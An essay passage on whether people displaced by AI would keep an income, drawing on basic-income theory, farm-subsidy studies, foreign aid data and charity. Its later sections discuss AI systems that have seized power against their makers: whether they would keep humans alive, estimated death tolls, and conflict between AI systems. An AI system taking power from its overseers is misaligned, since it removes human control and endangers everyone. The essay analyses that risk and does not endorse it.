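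Trammell and Ho don't think a basic income must collapse when people's labour loses its value. Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, including the disabled and the elderly, and no law of nature requires them to stop. They describe such support as an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the courts and tax inspectors that the others pay for will punish him. The others keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped.

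Suppose each of a thousand owners pays 1 million dollars a year towards a basic income and earns 5 million a year from dealing with the other owners. An owner who stopped paying would save 1 million but lose 5 million if the others then refused to deal with him, so he pays. This works even if the recipients have no leverage and the owners feel no goodwill towards them.

The arrangement is weaker than it looks, because the same owners could agree to stop paying and keep dealing with one another. Each would save 1 million dollars and lose nothing. Trammell and Ho make this point about philanthropy, which could in theory rest on the same kind of mutual pressure. They think it could end if the rich renegotiated, or after a shock to the "history of play", meaning what the owners have seen one another do. For example, if a war interrupted the payments for two years and the owners continued to cooperate,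 they would learn that stopping was safe. Alaska's politicians may have learned something similar in 2016.

A tax is harder to renegotiate than a gift because the owners also have to change the law, and voters can resist. But the more the owners control the government, the more a basic income resembles philanthropy. AI managers could also make renegotiation easier if they bargained quickly and could prove to one another what they would do. The point about AI managers is an inference, since Trammell and Ho don't discuss them.

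Today's transfers to the elderly are also weaker evidence for this equilibrium than they seem, because pensioners can vote and have the support of workers who expect to retire. We can't tell from these transfers how well rich people's willingness to punish one another would sustain transfers on its own.

Owning shares puts people in a stronger position than receiving a basic income, because the income ends when the payers stop paying, while shares stay with their owner until someone takes them. Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out shares when people could buy them with their basic income. One answer is that many people would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trust the state to look after them. Small investors may also be unable to buy into private firms, whereas a large public fund could. But a government that handed out shares would have to decide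 whether people could sell them. If it allowed sales, some people would end up with nothing, like the samurai who sold their bonds, while a ban would leave people dependent on the state to enforce it.

An off switch would give people without jobs something like a strike, since they could stop the machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that devices for destroying vital equipment would be extremely dangerous. They include it mainly to show how far control could go. Even if people could be trusted with the switches, the switches would give them less leverage as the economy grew. If the stock of machines doubled every year and only the original machines had switches, people could shut down less than a thousandth of the stock after ten years. To prevent this, the law would have to require a switch in every new machine, and people would need enough leverage to keep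 that law in force.

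## Transfers given from sympathy and transfers won by leverage

People who had no effective vote, owned no shares and could not shut the AI systems down could still receive money from others who wished them well. But unless people support farmers partly out of sympathy, the farm precedent gives no reason to expect such gifts.

### Would the payments continue?

A transfer comes from sympathy to the extent that it would continue if its recipients could no longer reward or harm anyone. Most transfers would probably continue in part. If a government pays a group 100 a year and would still pay 30 after the group lost all its power, sympathy accounts for 30 and leverage for the other 70.

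The 30 need not all come from sympathy. Habit and law can keep payments going for years, as they did for the samurai. Some payers may also support the transfers as a kind of insurance, because they expect to need the money themselves one day.

Recipients can also have powerful allies. Children can't vote, but their parents can, and governments have wanted children to become workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People with advanced dementia rarely vote either, but their families do, and most voters expect to grow old. Disabled people have organised on their own behalf. In March 1990, dozens of American protesters left their wheelchairs and crutches and pulled themselves up the Capitol steps, and Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act a few months later.

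A person with a severe intellectual disability and no family comes closer to having no leverage. Rich countries pay for the care of such people, but the care has sometimes been terrible. By 1965, New York's Willowbrook State School held about 6,000 disabled people in buildings with room for about 4,000, and many of them lived in filth. Sympathy had been enough to keep the payments going, but conditions improved only after a television report shocked the public in 1972 and residents' parents sued the state.

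Nobody can observe what farmers would receive without leverage, but researchers can ask why people who gain nothing from farm support favour it.

### Photographs of a rice field

Many people favour protecting farmers. Naoi and Kume (2011), in *Explaining Mass Support for Agricultural Protectionism*, cite a 2009 survey in which 43 percent of Americans thought it wrong to cut farm subsidies and 44 percent thought it right. In their own survey in Japan that year, just over 55 percent wanted to keep out farm imports to protect Japanese agriculture, although only about 4 percent of respondents were farmers.

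To find out why, Naoi and Kume ran an online experiment with 1,200 Japanese adults in December 2008, when the financial crisis was costing many temporary workers their jobs. They randomly divided the participants into three groups of 400. One group saw photographs of an office, a car factory and a rice field, to make them think about work. Another saw a supermarket, an electronics shop and a clothes shop, to make them think as consumers. The third saw no photographs. Everyone then said whether the growth in food imports was good or bad.

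More than half of each group said growing food imports were bad, about twice as many as objected to growing imports in general. Photographs of shopping made no difference, but photographs of work raised opposition to food imports by 9 percentage points, even though fewer than one in a hundred participants were farmers.

Naoi and Kume compared two explanations: sympathy for farmers as poor, hard-working people, and projection, in which people who fear for their own jobs see their situation in the farmers'. The results fit projection better. Among people who thought they would struggle to find a comparable job, the work photographs raised opposition to food imports from 49.8 to 64.2 percent. The increase was 17.6 points among temporary workers and 12.1 points among people over 50. Without the photographs, people with insecure jobs were less opposed to imports than people with secure ones, perhaps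 because they needed cheap food.

The evidence for sympathy was weak. Before the experiment, nearly half the participants had chosen "sweat" as one of three words they associated with producers. The photographs had no clear effect on these people, or on those who wanted more redistribution from rich to poor. The photographs raised opposition by 15.5 points among people with relatives in farming, but family loyalty could explain this.

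This evidence is only moderately strong. When Naoi and Kume tested both explanations together, most of the results for job insecurity were significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual. Their measure of sympathy was also crude, because they defined "producers" to include factory and service workers, so someone who chose "sweat" may not have been thinking of farmers.

Projection doesn't depend on farmers' political power, since insecure workers would see themselves in farmers even if farmers had none. These workers might support people displaced by AI even more readily, because AI would threaten their own jobs too. But this support would shrink as automation spread. The owners of AI-run firms wouldn't fear unemployment, and the workers who did would have less and less money to give. This argument goes well beyond the original result about Japanese food imports, but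 it suggests that goodwill might be greatest while many people still have jobs to lose.

### An outdated picture of the poor farmer

Sympathy can outlast the hardship that caused it. Naoi and Kume note that the average Japanese farm household has had a higher income than the average employee's household since 1975. Yet when sociologists asked people to rank occupations by social standing, farmers scored 45 in 1975 and 46 in 1995, about the same as taxi drivers and hairdressers. These scores show that public opinion of farmers hardly changed while their finances improved, though a score for social standing doesn't prove that people thought farmers were poor.

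The median American farm household has had a higher income than the median American household since the late 1990s. In 2023 the median was about 98,000 dollars for farm households and about 81,000 for all households. Most of farm households' income comes from jobs away from the farm, and more than half of them lose money on farming itself, so the image of the struggling farmer is partly right. But a taxpayer who thinks that farm subsidies mainly help poor families is mistaken.

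An outdated picture of this kind could help displaced people or hurt them. If AI made everyone rich, the public could go on for decades thinking of them as victims. But if the economy boomed while they became poorer, comfortable people might go on believing that anyone who really wanted a job could find one.

### Who seems to deserve help

The sociologist Wim van Oorschot has identified five things that affect whether people want to help someone: whether they are to blame for their situation, how great their need is, whether they belong to the same group as the people helping, whether they seem grateful, and whether they have contributed or will contribute something in return. In a survey of 23 European countries, van Oorschot found that people in almost every country considered the elderly most deserving, followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants.

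Farmers do well by most of these standards. They work long hours, drought and falling prices aren't their fault, and everyone eats what they grow. Naoi and Kume cite a study by Lu, Scheve and Slaughter, who argue that altruism helps explain why industries with many low-skilled workers, such as farming, get so much protection in countries as different as the United States and China.

Displaced people would probably get less sympathy than the elderly but more than the unemployed. A radiologist who had worked for 30 years before AI replaced her would have contributed a great deal and would hardly be to blame. Her grandson, who had never had a job, would have contributed nothing by the usual measure. If nearly everyone were in his position, fewer people would think him lazy. But the remaining workers might still resent paying for him, and so might the owners, who could believe they had earned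 their wealth.

### What rich countries give to people who can't vote for it

Foreign aid is a rough measure of how much people give to those who cannot vote in the giver's country. According to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), its main group of donor countries gave 174.3 billion dollars in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income. By contrast, governments in OECD countries spend about 21 percent of output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, mostly for their own citizens.

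Leverage can't explain all of this gap, because people also care more about their compatriots than about foreigners. Most displaced humans would be the donors' compatriots, and some would be their relatives, so the aid rate may understate how much sympathy other people would have for them.

But the aid rate also overstates how much donors give from sympathy alone, because governments often give aid to get something back. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent on average when the country takes a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council, where the United States might want its vote. In 2025 Ukraine received 44.9 billion dollars in aid, including money from European Union institutions, which was more than the donor countries gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa. Many people in Europe surely sympathise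 with Ukrainians, but their governments also want Ukraine to hold off Russia. Eurodad (2026), a European network of development groups, complains that donors increasingly use aid for "geo-strategic and commercial considerations".

Aid can also fall quickly. In 2025 it fell by 23.1 percent after inflation, the largest drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9 percent. Aid to the poorest countries fell slightly more than average. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) reports that direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent in 2025 and projects a further fall of 11.6 percent in 2026. If governments had chosen the cuts out of sympathy, they would probably have spared the people in greatest need.

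The donors hadn't become poorer. The OECD calculates that aid would have grown by 1.4 percent in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of their income. Instead it expects net aid, which subtracts repayments of old loans, to fall from 0.25 percent of national income in 2025 to 0.23 percent in 2026 and 0.21 percent by 2028. This forecast may be optimistic. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* points out that aid in 2025 was 11 billion dollars below even the more pessimistic of the OECD's two scenarios from that June.

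The OECD attributes the aid cuts partly to tight budgets and partly to governments' wish to spend more on defence. Foreigners who lost aid could not vote against the cuts. When Alaska's governor halved the state's dividend, by contrast, voters could at least elect someone who promised to restore it.

### A small share of an economy a hundred times larger

Even 0.26 percent would be a lot of money in a large enough economy. The table shows how much each person would receive per year at different rates of giving if the donor countries divided the money equally among their own 1.1 billion people.

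| Share of income given | Today's economy | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 percent (OECD projection for 2028) | $130 | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| 0.26 percent (all donors, 2025) | $160 | $1,600 | $16,000 |
| 1.03 percent (Norway, 2025) | $630 | $6,300 | $63,000 |

In an economy a hundred times larger, transfers at the 2025 rate would equal 26 percent of the donor countries' present national income. That is less than half of what their workers earn now, but if the donors shared the money only within their own countries, a family of four would get about 64,000 dollars a year. If they shared it with everyone on Earth, each person would get about 2,100 dollars a year.

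The calculation assumes that people give the same share of their income as they grow richer. This is doubtful, because donor countries gave about half a percent of their income in aid in the early 1960s, roughly twice today's rate, when they were much poorer. If the rate halved again while the economy grew a hundredfold, the payment would be about 8,000 dollars.

It also assumes that 16,000 dollars would buy what it buys now. AI could make most goods much cheaper, but AI-run firms might bid up the price of land and energy, which people need for housing and food. The economy would also have to become very large before the gift was enough to live on. At 15 percent growth a year, it would take 33 years to grow a hundredfold. After ten years, the same rate of giving would provide only about 640 dollars per person.

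The most doubtful assumption is that future donors would resemble today's. Aid now comes from elected governments, whose taxpayers each contribute a little. In an AI-run economy, the money might have to come from a few human owners or from AI systems.

### Seventy-seven dollars from Bernard Arnault

Human owners would probably give something. Americans donated about 590 billion dollars to charity in 2024, around 2 percent of output. But donors choose their own causes, and the largest share went to religious organisations. About 90 billion dollars, or roughly 0.3 percent of output, went to food banks, shelters and similar services. That is close to the rate for foreign aid.

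Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that an AI's great wealth is not by itself a reason to expect even a tiny gift from it. He was answering people who think that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Such an AI might surround the sun with solar panels to capture all of the sun's energy. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight and give up about 0.000000045 percent of that energy.

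Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for 77 dollars of his 170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send it unless he wants to. People couldn't count on earning the money from an AI either, since it might get anything they offered more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky claims only that being rich doesn't make someone care about your particular goal, which leaves open that Arnault does some good.

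One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given money to charity, and another put the total at around 100 million dollars. That is about 0.06 percent of his fortune, but more than a million times what Yudkowsky's stranger asked for. Anyone who predicted that Arnault would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right, but a person who expected to receive some of it personally would almost certainly have been wrong.

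A further objection was that Arnault would go broke if he gave 77 dollars to everyone who might ask, whereas there is only one Earth. The writer Gwern replied that older AI systems could also want planets, and that a newer system might see no reason to put humans first. If AI systems controlled the wealth, displaced humans could therefore have to compete with older AI systems for sympathy.

### Would slight concern be enough?

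Yudkowsky's argument leaves open whether AI systems would care about people at all. If they did, even slightly, they could keep people alive with very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's figures, everyone on Earth needs only 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

The researchers who disagree about this are mostly discussing AI that has taken power against its makers' wishes, so they ask whether people would survive, not how large a basic income they would get. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI indifferent to people would use up the resources they need to live. He gives horses as an example of what can happen when someone does care. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. It now has more than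 6 million horses, mainly because people enjoy keeping them, but the number has recovered only as far as people wanted.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that an AI would probably gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and Christiano notes that people willingly spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods they don't believe in. The 2025 aid rate is 2.6 million times larger than a billionth.

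Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates an 85 percent chance that AI systems that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that this motive would exist and be enough to stop industrial growth from killing them. The motive could come from the AI's own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cared about humans. Including other dangers, such as fighting during the takeover, raises the estimated death toll to about half of humanity. These numbers are guesses, and one reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

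An AI could also care about people in a way they wouldn't like. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples. An AI might grant every wish, including one to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or alter them to suit its own tastes, much as conservationists might want to remove the cruelest parasites from nature. It might decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber humans.

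This objection is more worrying for people's freedom than for their income. A cash payment is fairly simple to get right, and recipients can spend it as they choose. But Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully safe. If so, nobody should expect AI systems that had escaped human control to be even slightly generous by default.

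People would have better prospects if AI systems still did roughly what their makers intended. Companies such as Anthropic already try to train their models to care about people. If that training worked and lasted, the models' concern wouldn't depend on votes or strikes. Humans would have used their leverage over how AI was built to secure sympathy that continued after the leverage was gone.

### Whether competition would wear concern away

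An AI-run firm that gave money away would have less to invest, so less generous rivals might outgrow it. The larger the gift, the faster this would happen. Suppose every firm earns 15 percent a year on its capital and reinvests whatever it doesn't give away. A firm that gives away 10 percent of its earnings will be half the size of an otherwise identical rival that gives nothing after about 53 years. At the aid rate of 0.26 percent, this takes about 2,000 years, and at a billionth of earnings it takes more than 5 billion years.

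Ordinary competition for growth would therefore seriously threaten a generous basic income but hardly threaten a tiny gift. A race in which the winner took everything would be far more dangerous. If two AI systems were at war, protecting people might delay one of them by only a few days, but that could be enough for it to lose. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Redwood Research adds that impatient systems might refuse to wait. A patient one might put off its generosity until it had beaten its rivals, which would be too late for people who needed food in the meantime.

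Caring can also be an advantage. *Niceness is unnatural* describes the view that kindness survives among humans because people can tell who really cares about them and prefer to deal with those who do. AI-run firms might also do better by treating people well while the firms still needed human customers or permission from human voters. But this advantage would disappear if people lost that leverage.

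Other AI systems might then be the ones to reward kindness. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that destroyed the people who made it would look like an untrustworthy partner to any other AI it met. Another replied that humans would be like rocks to such an AI, unable to negotiate, so other AI systems wouldn't count harming them as a betrayal. The reply isn't decisive, because people think worse of someone who mistreats a dog, even though a dog can't make a contract.
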